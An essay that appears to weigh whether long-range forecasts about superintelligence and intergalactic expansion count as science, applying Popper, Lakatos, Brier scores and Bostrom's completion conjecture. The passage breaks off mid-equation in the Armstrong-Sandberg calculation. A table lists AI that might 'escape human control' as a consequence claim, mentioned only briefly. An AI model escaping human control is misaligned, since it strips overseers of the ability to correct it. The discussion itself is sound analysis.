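# Whether long-range technological forecasts about superintelligence can count as scientific forecasts

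## What is forecast and what makes a forecast scientific

A long-range technological forecast is a statement about what technology will exist, or what people will do with it, at least ten years in the future. Many are modest, such as forecasts of the price of solar panels or the speed of aircraft. Since the mid-twentieth century, a smaller group of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers has made much more ambitious ones, about machines more capable than any person and about intelligence spreading from Earth through space. Critics call these forecasts science fiction, while the forecasters defend them by citing measured trends and known physics. The disagreement matters in practice because such forecasts can influence decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND,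 found that a few influential models of AI progress now shape expectations in research, industry and government.

Two claims will serve as representative examples. Claim A is that a civilization from Earth will be able to reach other galaxies. Claim B is that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2035.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has gone further than claim A. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces his argument from the steady improvement of microchips to a general law of accelerating returns, and then to intelligence spreading from Earth until it saturates the universe. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that machines beyond human intelligence were bound to come, partly because nobody would want a rival to build them first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a weaker version in 2009, in which the outcome is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence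 proves feasible, neither of which is guaranteed.

More people hold Claim B, and some of them expect superintelligence well before 2035. Fortune reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those who now expect superintelligence by 2030, and notes that there are many skeptics. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

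### What the words mean

Superintelligence here means AI *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the definition Lifland and colleagues use. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Floridi 2022, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*). Lifland and colleagues' definition is slightly less demanding because "virtually all" allows a few exceptions.

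Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016. It is defined by the AI's effects, whereas superintelligence is defined by ability, and either could come without the other. Cheap, merely good AI might transform an economy, and a superintelligence might be used for a while only inside the company that built it, with no visible effect on anyone. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it transforms society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

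Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their median for the full automation of human labor was 2116, 69 years later, although machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do their jobs. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of AI speculation, Grba (2025) argues that vague terms like superintelligence leave room for unfounded claims, and the gap between the two medians lends this some support. The remedy is to write down in advance what would count as the forecast coming true. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, a criterion precise enough to settle a bet is usually narrower than the idea behind it and therefore easier to meet, so the dates on forecasting platforms are probably too early for the broader idea.

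(Claim B was a long-range forecast for anyone who made it in 2025 or before. Made in December 2026 it falls a year short of the ten-year line, but it raises the same difficulties.)

### Forecasts, projections, conditional forecasts and scenarios

People use "forecast" for several kinds of statement, and it is easy to judge one kind by standards meant for another. In the strict sense, a forecast commits its maker to a view of what will happen. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest software task that an AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

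A projection only extends a trend arithmetically. In Cotra's example, task length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025 and was about five hours at the start of 2026. At the same pace, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised that figure to a forecast of 24 hours, judging that the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one. If the trend changes, the forecast is wrong even though the projection's arithmetic was correct.

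A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Lifland and colleagues expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, *assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown*. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on copies of it alone than on the best human research team without AI. If governments impose a long pause, nobody can mark the forecast right or wrong. This condition is reasonable, but it leaves a loophole unless someone specifies beforehand how much of a slowdown counts as substantial.

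A scenario commits its author to less than a forecast does. In a January 1999 lecture, the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto defined a scenario as one path from the present state of a system to an end state that people hope for or fear. Sarma and colleagues give the example of defense planners, who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is. Their scenario would not be wrong if the conflict never happened.

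### Popper and Lakatos

The best-known standard for science comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this standard because one black swan would refute it. A statement that something exists, with no place or time specified, fails because no finite search could show it to be false.

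Claim A has nearly that form. It carries no date, so a failure to reach another galaxy by the year 3000, or by the year 3,000,000, would not contradict it. Only the extinction of everything descended from Earth would, or a discovery in physics that rules such journeys out. Claim B is much better placed. On 1 January 2036 people can look and see, as long as they agree on what they are looking for. Niiniluoto made the same point from the other side about Nostradamus, the sixteenth-century seer, whose reputation rests on verses ambiguous enough for readers to fit them to events afterwards. (Popper had a further argument, that nobody can predict history where it depends on discoveries not yet made. That is a separate objection from the demand that a claim be able to fail.)

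Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought the rule rejected theories too quickly. When a prediction fails, scientists usually adjust a secondary assumption rather than drop the theory, and they are often right to. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programs over time. He called a program progressive if its revisions predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if its revisions only explained away past failures. One of his favorite examples was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 1758. It did, more than fifty years after Halley published the prediction, so distance in time does not by itself make a forecast unscientific. But forecasters of superintelligence lack the kind of well-tested theory that Halley relied on.

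Lakatos's standard is useful for judging forecasts like the one by Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months before their November 2026 update, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would by then be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. They then read a new report by the evaluation group METR as implying that factor. They kept the model, selected the simulated histories that matched the new figure, and published a list of possible reasons for the error. Under a strict reading of Popper's rule, this looks like rescuing the model from refutation. Lakatos would have asked whether the repaired model predicts anything new, and it does. When matched to the 1.7 figure alone, it gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, which readers can check soon.

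### Scoring a probability

People who study forecasting as a skill, such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock, object that most forecasters say only that something "could" or "may well" happen, so nobody can judge whether they were right. These researchers ask for a probability, wait for the outcome and score the forecast against it.

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed a version of it in 1950. Let $p$ be the stated probability, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap,

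$$(p - o)^2,$$

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts, because exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who states $p$ should expect a score of $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $p = q$. With a true chance of 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.20, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25.

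Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If someone gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty should happen. Calibration is necessary, but it can be achieved with little knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A colleague says 90% on 20 of those days, 18 of them wet, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of them wet. The colleague is equally well calibrated but scores 0.12. The constant 30% forecast is a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill. For technology, the natural baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". It therefore helps that Cotra published the trend's figure next to the forecast, because once the year's result is in,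 anyone can check whether the added judgment brought the estimate closer than the trend alone.

### Futures studies

In a lecture published as *Voidaanko tulevaisuudesta tietää?* ("Can the future be known?"), Niiniluoto starts from Plato's sense of knowledge, which has to be true and well justified. Aristotle already wondered whether a sentence about tomorrow's sea battle is true or false today. If it is neither, nobody can know it. Niiniluoto therefore does not use the word "know" for such cases, but he still asks for justification. People can guess how the world will develop and support the guess with reasons drawn from the present state of things, trends, and the fairly stable ways in which humans behave. The guess is then more or less probable relative to what they know now. On this view, science consists of giving such reasons publicly, exposing them to tests and criticism, and withholding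 judgment where the evidence does not yet settle a question.

The encyclopedia article *Prediction and Futures Studies* similarly treats the account of how the present turns into the end-point as the scientific part of prediction. If a prediction gives only the end-point, critics have nothing to examine.

Niiniluoto thought the main task of futures studies, as an academic field, is to map the alternative futures open to us and weigh how probable and how desirable they are, rather than to tell people what will happen. Much of that work uses conditional forecasts about whether A would follow if we reached situation B and did X. Judging how desirable a future is depends on values, which no empirical science supplies.

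### The four tests

Put together, these standards yield four tests. A long-range forecast counts as scientific to the extent that:

1. people can judge it right or wrong, by a stated time and a stated criterion (from Popper);
2. it rests on reasons that others can test (from Niiniluoto, and from Lakatos's demand that a program keep predicting new facts);
3. the forecaster gives the uncertainty in numbers (from forecasting research);
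4. it comes from a method that somebody has checked against outcomes and against a baseline (from forecasting research, with Lakatos behind it).

No one who proposed these standards asked for all four, and some of the standards conflict. The sharpest conflict is between Popper and those who score forecasts. If 2036 begins without superintelligence, that does not refute someone who gave claim B an 80% probability, since one in five such forecasts should fail. No single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 100%. Popper recognized this problem and proposed that scientists agree to treat very improbable runs of results as refutations, which works for dice and daily weather but not for an event that can happen only once.

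That is why the last test covers the method as well as the claim. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts to calibrate against among the field's main weaknesses, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the record of AI forecasters so far as underwhelming. Forecasters can score the same method on shorter-range questions, as they could in Cotra's example. This check is indirect, because a method that is accurate over one year may not be accurate over ten.

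A forecasting platform that averages thousands of guesses may be well calibrated on short-range questions without offering any argument that a critic could examine. Someone who judges forecasts only by their scores would accept this, but Niiniluoto, who requires reasons, should not. Niiniluoto's standard is better for long-range claims, because the scores arrive too late to help anyone who must decide now, and until then only the reasons can be inspected.

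Some futures researchers would reject the emphasis on accuracy. A post on a University of Turku blog, *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?*, questions whether accurate prediction of particular events is the right standard, given that the field aims mainly to improve understanding and challenge conventional thinking. This is a fair defense of scenarios, but it doesn't exempt claim B, which includes a date, from being judged on accuracy. It also doesn't justify secrecy about method. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller, who work in the same field, count scientific rigor among its basic challenges and ask whether some of its output is more than trend-spotting with arbitrary interpretation by a closed group.

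Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly because they hold different philosophies of history and technological change, and only secondarily because they read the technical evidence differently. If that fully explained the disagreement, requiring testable reasons would accomplish little. Their account seems right about Kurzweil's cosmic law, but it fits Lifland and colleagues less well, since they revised their dates within weeks when a measurement contradicted their model.

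### Bengio's two answers

Yoshua Bengio states the dispute plainly in his post *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He was responding to an article in the newspaper La Presse of 23 January 2022, which repeated predictions that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and be a billion times smarter by mid-century. CTV News published a shorter version, *Could AI one day be smarter than the human brain?*, on 1 February, so the post dates from late January 2022.

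Bengio wrote that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions". Researchers disagreed about the future pace of progress, and research can stall for decades, as the search for a single theory of the physical forces has, or advance quickly after a breakthrough, as deep learning did. Bengio therefore thought readers should be more wary of more exact predictions. In the same post, however, Bengio was highly confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves, reasoning that brains are machines, so at least human-level intelligence is possible, and that an AI could have more memory, more data and fewer evolved biases. Bengio was unsure about AI *wildly* smarter than humans, citing computational problems whose difficulty appeared at the time to grow exponentially.

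The two halves are consistent, because one concerns whether superintelligence can be built and the other concerns when. The argument from the brain shows only that human-level intelligence can exist, so the step to "much better" needs further support. The argument against dates is strongest against forecasts of a single year. Unpredictable breakthroughs are a reason to spread a probability over many years, and experts often disagree in sciences that forecast well. The remaining objection is that forecasters must justify how wide the spread should be, and in 2022 Bengio saw no basis for doing so.

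In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote in 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He changed his estimate because of the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose reasoning had improved with probably little more than added computing power and training. He also accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that human-level AI would automatically become superhuman, since computers can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people can by talking. TIME reports that Hinton had separately reached the same range for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks.

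Counted from 2023, the interval runs from 2028 to 2043. The forecast scores 0.01 if human-level AI arrives in that interval and 0.81 if it does not. It meets the test of giving numbers, and it can be judged if people can agree on what "human-level" means. It does not come from a checked method, and Bengio did not claim that it did. He wrote in the same post that neither mathematical models of research and politics nor statistics from past experience can settle the debate. He meant the forecast to guide action, and borrowed an example from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled how he and Enrico Fermi responded in 1939 to the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi put the possibility at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

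Bengio's later statements are looser. In January 2026, according to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026), he described possibilities ranging from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology hits unseen limits. In late 2026, an interviewer in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* asked him whether AI far beyond human intelligence would come sooner rather than later. He gave no date, but said the point at which "things could go wrong" now seemed nearer than before, partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

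## Separate what is possible from what will happen and when

Bengio could be confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves and still reject every date for it, because the two claims need different evidence. Most long-range forecasts mix four kinds of claim. A possibility claim is that the laws of nature allow some technology. An attainment claim is that someone will eventually develop it. A dated claim is that it will exist by a stated time. A consequence claim is about how people will use it and what will follow.

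| Kind of claim | Other galaxies (claim A) | Superintelligence (claim B) | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Physics allows a craft to reach another galaxy in working order | Physics allows superintelligence | Well-tested physical law, or a natural example |
| Attainment | A civilization from Earth will one day be able to send such a craft | Someone will one day build it | Reasons to think that work will continue and that no step will defeat it |
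| Dated | None | It will exist by the end of 2035 | Measured rates of progress, with their errors |
| Consequence | The civilization will go, and will settle what it reaches | The AI will take over most research, or escape human control | Evidence about motives, institutions and the behavior of the AI itself |

Claim A is an attainment claim, so it would be true even of a civilization that could reach other galaxies but chose to stay home. Kurzweil's idea that intelligence will saturate the universe is a consequence claim, and better rocket physics does little to support it.

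Claim B can be true only if superintelligence is possible and someone eventually builds it. Suppose a reader gives 95% to superintelligence being possible, 90% to someone eventually building it if it is possible, and 35% to its existing by the end of 2035 if anyone ever builds it. The probability of claim B is the product of the three, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.35, or about 30%. If a critic persuades the reader to cut the 35% to 5%, claim B falls to about 4%, but the attainment claim, that someone eventually builds superintelligence, stays at about 86%.

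Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century, and Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Both dates passed without such a machine. Bostrom noted in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that the expected date had been receding by about a year per year, with Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of 2045 as the latest example. These failed forecasts have done little to change minds because they count against the methods that produced the dates but are weak evidence about whether anyone will ever build such a machine.

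### Bostrom's argument

Most of Bostrom's paper concerns claims without dates. To defend them, he has to show that predicting further into the future does not always make a forecast less reliable, contrary to the common view. He gives the example of a traveler whose location one hour into her journey may be very hard to guess, though it is easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours.

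The example shows that distant events are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. It works because the traveler has a destination and corrects her wrong turns. The weather isn't heading anywhere in this way, and a forecast for a day next month is much worse than one for tomorrow. Anyone who applies the example to technology still has to show that technology is more like the journey than the weather.

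Bostrom also answered two policy scholars, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They thought societies needed knowledge, the capacity to learn from experience and resilient institutions. Bostrom replied that learning from experience helps only if past lessons will still apply, which is itself a prediction. He also argued that if we can rule out even one scenario, or criticize one set of probabilities as less reasonable than another, the future is to that degree predictable.

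The next step is to find out which technologies are possible. For this, Bostrom relied on what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulation and derivation from established laws to study physical systems that nobody can build yet. Nanotechnology Now, a nanotechnology website, describes it as a bridge between scientists, who test theories, and engineers, who use only the most reliable ones. Drexler's main example, in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, was machinery that would assemble products molecule by molecule.

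The essay *Theoretical Applied Science* defends such work against the complaint that it is only talk. Critics who say this judge the work as ordinary engineering, with products due next year or next decade, and the essay blames some enthusiasts for encouraging that mistake with false optimism about near-term machines. In other words, the enthusiasts used evidence that something was possible as if it showed when it would happen.

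The method may not settle even what is possible. Bostrom conceded that a considerable amount of this work on molecular manufacturing had produced no consensus about whether it is feasible. Living cells prove that molecular machines can work, but a cell's machines are floppy and operate amid constant random motion, so they don't prove that Drexler's stiff machines would work.

Superintelligence has a better natural example in the human brain, but the brain shows only that human-level intelligence is possible. Bostrom discusses uploading as a way to go beyond that level. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, and run the result as software. If that worked, they could copy the mind in minutes or hours and perhaps run it thousands of times faster than the original. At a thousandfold speed-up, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. This makes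 "much better than the best humans" plausible for tasks where more time and more workers help. The argument is less convincing for tasks that need an insight the original person would never have had, and it assumes that a computer can match a brain.

To get from "possible" to "will happen", Bostrom then proposed the technological completion conjecture. He conjectured that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. A capability is what a technology lets people do, such as crossing an ocean in a day, and several technologies may provide it. Bostrom compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where we pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if we keep pouring. Even a field that nobody funds eventually advances, because better instruments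 and general understanding make progress so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

People often state the conjecture in a stronger form. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as covering *all* capabilities that the laws of physics allow, without the qualifiers "important" or "basic". That version is much easier to dispute, since people may never bother to acquire a trivial capability.

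Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into four families:

- extinction;
- recurrent collapse, in which civilization falls and recovers over and over;
- a plateau, in which technology levels off for good near or somewhat above today's level;
- posthumanity, his name for a level of technology or wealth that radically changes the human condition, for example by multiplying the life span.

Claims A and B both fall under posthumanity, and the most obvious alternative is extinction. In 2002, Bostrom argued that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruins its prospects, below 25%. A reader who accepts that figure, and thinks such a disaster would come before intergalactic travel and prevent it, can't give claim A a probability above 75%, however strong the case from physics that such travel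 is possible.

Recurrent collapse is less plausible over longer periods. If each cycle has a 5% chance of ending in extinction or a lasting breakthrough, the chance that the pattern survives 100 cycles is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The pattern could continue forever if the chance of ending it shrank fast enough. If that chance started at 5% and halved with every cycle, the pattern would have about a 90% chance of never ending. Bostrom mentions this exception, but it is hard to think of a reason why the chance would keep falling that fast.

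### The argument against a permanent plateau

A plateau in progress needs a cause, and Bostrom considered three: physical law could forbid further progress, progress could be too difficult, or people could decide to stop. He saw no physical law that forbade it.

Bostrom's argument rests mainly on his answer about difficulty, which is that it delays a feasible technology but does not prevent it. If a technology requires 50 successive advances and each takes 20 years on average, the whole series takes about 1,000 years. Doubling the number of steps doubles the wait, but the series still ends as long as each step is feasible. Bostrom therefore asked skeptics whether they doubted that a technology was feasible or only that it would come soon, and whether they thought it would still not exist in 200 years, or in 10,000.

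The argument depends on development lasting long enough. If each year carries a 0.1% chance that development ends for good, the chance that it lasts 1,000 years is only 37%. At 0.01% a year, it is 90%. A long delay can therefore prevent an outcome, because it leaves more time for a disaster to happen first. Bostrom's partial reply was that the yearly risk may fall sharply once civilization has spread to several planets.

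Bostrom also admitted that some difficulties do not break up into feasible steps. A machine might depend on 300 yes-or-no design choices, for example. If engineers can test each choice separately, they need 300 tests. If the machine does nothing until every choice is right, they may have to try as many as 2 to the power of 300 designs, a number with 91 digits. Bostrom accepted that the skeptic would have a case if every route to posthumanity ran through enormously complex systems of this sort, but he thought that unlikely.

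Good evidence supports his view in the case of human-level intelligence. Evolution reached it through a long series of animals that each worked well enough to reproduce, so at least one path of small steps leads there. No such evidence exists for a craft that must run for millions of years without repair from home.

The remaining possibility is that people decide to stop. Bostrom argued that such a decision would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to do so without mind control or total surveillance, since those might change the human condition as much as the forbidden technology would. This is a persuasive argument against expecting a *permanent* halt, but it has little bearing on claim B, which a ten-year pause would make false.

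### Could anyone refute the completion conjecture?

Bostrom insisted that the conjecture is not a tautology, and described two ways it could be false. One is that some capability might be consistent with physics but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. The 300-choice machine would be an example if it were the only way to obtain something important.

People might also be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research as a whole continues. A taboo or lack of interest would have to last however cheap the technology became. That is hard to imagine for a cure that one rich person could pay for, but easier to imagine for early intergalactic travel, which might take a large share of a civilization's resources for centuries and bring no return to anyone alive at the start.

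So the conjecture could be false, but it is doubtful that anyone could find out. Like claim A, it has no deadline, so a defender can always say that a missing capability will come later. If research ends first, that doesn't refute the conjecture either, because it applies only if research continues.

Bostrom could reply that "every person now alive will die" has the same logical form. A person who reached 300 would not refute it, since they might still die at 301, but nobody thinks it unscientific. We accept it because we understand how bodies fail and because billions of people have died. This is a good reply, because a claim without a deadline can still rest on evidence. But the conjecture has much weaker support than human mortality. Past inventions are a biased sample, because historians can list the capabilities people obtained but not the possible ones they missed.

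A supporter could derive forecasts that can fail, for example by listing the capabilities that researchers in theoretical applied science had judged feasible by a certain year and predicting what share of them would exist fifty years later. Bostrom instead presented the idea as a conjecture and invited readers who found it roughly right to look for exceptions. Until someone makes such a forecast, people can judge claim A only by the reasons given for it.

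### Nordmann's objection

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that writers about future technology often skip the conditions their claims depend on. In debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he found that writers repeatedly began with "if" and a remote technical possibility, then described a consequence that needs attention now, as though the possibility were inevitable. He called this "foreshortening the conditional".

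One of Nordmann's examples concerns aging. We can reasonably say that *if* we could ever stop it, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But when the "if" is dropped, people who doubt that the research will succeed are treated as if they were already accomplices to murder. Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where the public first asked whether the trend was real and only then what to do about it.

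The slip can happen twice with claim B. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2035 an 80% chance if investment keeps growing and no government forces a long pause, and a 10% chance otherwise. If there is a 50% chance of both conditions holding, the probability of claim B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. A journalist who reports 80% leaves out the conditions. An official who then writes "when superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, governments will have to..." also leaves out the probability, and readers end up debating a consequence claim as though claim B were settled.

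Nordmann's second complaint bears on the completion conjecture. He distinguished what is physically possible, meaning anything that does not contradict the laws of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning anything people can build. Many promises about nanotechnology, he wrote, rest on the unexamined notion that the two are the same. Bostrom, at least, did examine this notion, by explicitly stating the step from physical to technical possibility as a conjecture and describing the ways it could fail.

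Nordmann also criticized a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well prove false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring "both are equally likely" from "we can't be sure". That reading is too harsh, because Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility. Nordmann was right that the essay's argument lacked an estimate of how likely it was. But he called the prospect "incredible" without giving an estimate either, and that judgment is harder to defend now that serious forecasters argue over whether human-level AI will take two years or twenty.

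His practical worry was that ethical attention is scarce, and that spending it on remote futures leaves less for present problems. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* describes this as the opportunity cost of worrying about something that may never happen. That cost is real, but it does not justify ignoring every uncertain event. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and they can do so sensibly because they consider the probability when deciding how much to pay.

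### Limits are conjectures too

Skeptics can mistake a conditional claim for an unconditional one as easily as enthusiasts can. For more than 25 years, computer scientists proved results of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no computer can solve this problem quickly". According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false.

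3-SAT is a logic puzzle with $n$ variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes up to $2^n$ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that although cleverer methods might help, there is some fixed $c > 0$ such that every method takes at least $2^{cn}$ time.

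Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, sets out the result. Apart from a smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The multiplier of $n$ in the exponent, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed $c$. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof of the refutation a month later.

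The multiplier shrinks very slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and set the unknown constant in the $O$ to 1, it is still 0.97 for a million variables. It reaches one half only when $n$ is $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. The refutation therefore disproves a supposed law but does not provide a practical faster program.

The result also does not make every supposedly hard problem easy. Fortnow points out that disproving the hypothesis does not disprove its consequences, and that the algorithm offers nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. P versus NP also remains open. This is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis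 del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the new algorithm does not meet that standard. The result removes some, but not all, of the support for Bengio's doubt about AI *wildly* smarter than people, which rested on problems that seemed exponentially hard.

The discovery slightly supports the completion conjecture. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), models at the two companies each found their refutation on 16 October. If Bostrom is right that results do not depend on who pursues them, such coincidences should be common. But both companies were training similar systems on much the same literature, so this was closer to a repetition of the same research than to two independent discoveries.

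Forecasters should ask what evidence supports any limit. The evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was largely that clever people had failed to find a faster method, and Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had openly doubted it for years. More than a century of experiments supports the main limit on claim A, that nothing travels faster than light.

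## Calculate how far a civilization could expand into space

The speed of light makes travel between galaxies slow but not impossible. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a craft moving at 80% of the speed of light would get there in a little over three million years. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to show that people could send one. They went well beyond claim A and calculated what it would take to launch craft toward every galaxy that anything from Earth can still reach.

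"Eternity in Six Hours", by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, uses "exploratory engineering", which is another name for Drexler's theoretical applied science. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with known physics than to show that anyone could build it. They therefore assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including self-copying and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task that can be done. These assumptions fill the same role as Bostrom's technological completion conjecture.

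### Taking Mercury apart

Each craft carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from whatever raw material it finds. Engineers call such craft von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They support this low figure with an example from nature, a one-gram acorn that can build an oak that makes more acorns. Their cautious upper limit of 500 tons comes from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

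The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors orbiting the Sun and collecting its light. Machines would make the mirrors from material mined on Mercury, starting with one square kilometer of solar panels on its surface. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometer receives about 9 billion watts. The panels convert a third of that into usable power, and a tenth of the usable power, 300 million watts, goes into launching rock off the planet. Launching each kilogram takes 9 million joules, so the machines lift about 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 billion kilograms in five years. Half of this becomes mirrors. At 3.9 kilograms per square meter, that is enough for about 670 square kilometers.

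One five-year round multiplies the collecting area by 670, and six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation gives 31 years. If each round multiplied the area only tenfold, surrounding it would take 17 rounds, or 85 years. The exact efficiencies therefore matter little, but the estimate depends on machines that can mine, refine and build for decades without people.

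### The six hours

Magnetic guns or lasers on the swarm would fire the craft, so a craft needs fuel only for braking. In the version that brakes with a fusion rocket, each craft has a mass of 15,000 kilograms and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

$$E = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

At this speed $\gamma$ is 1/0.6, or 1.667, so each craft needs 0.667 × 15,000 × 9 × 10^16, or about 9 × 10^20 joules. The expansion of the universe carries the most distant galaxies away too fast to catch, but 762 million are within reach. Sending two craft to each takes 1.52 billion craft and 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If the swarm delivers a third of that and the launchers lose half of what they receive, 6.3 × 10^25 watts remain. Dividing the total energy by this power gives about 21,600 seconds, the six hours of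 the title.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of craft | Galaxies within reach | Craft per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

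Claim A requires far less than this, and no material from Mercury. Launching one fusion craft toward Andromeda would take about 1.8 × 10^21 joules, including the launcher's losses, or roughly three years of the world's present energy use.

### Where the calculation is fragile

Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency of the braking rocket and the amount of dust between galaxies as their most vulnerable assumptions. A rocket that must lose speed $v$ with exhaust speed $u$ has to start with a mass of

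$$m_0 = m_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{u/c}\right),$$

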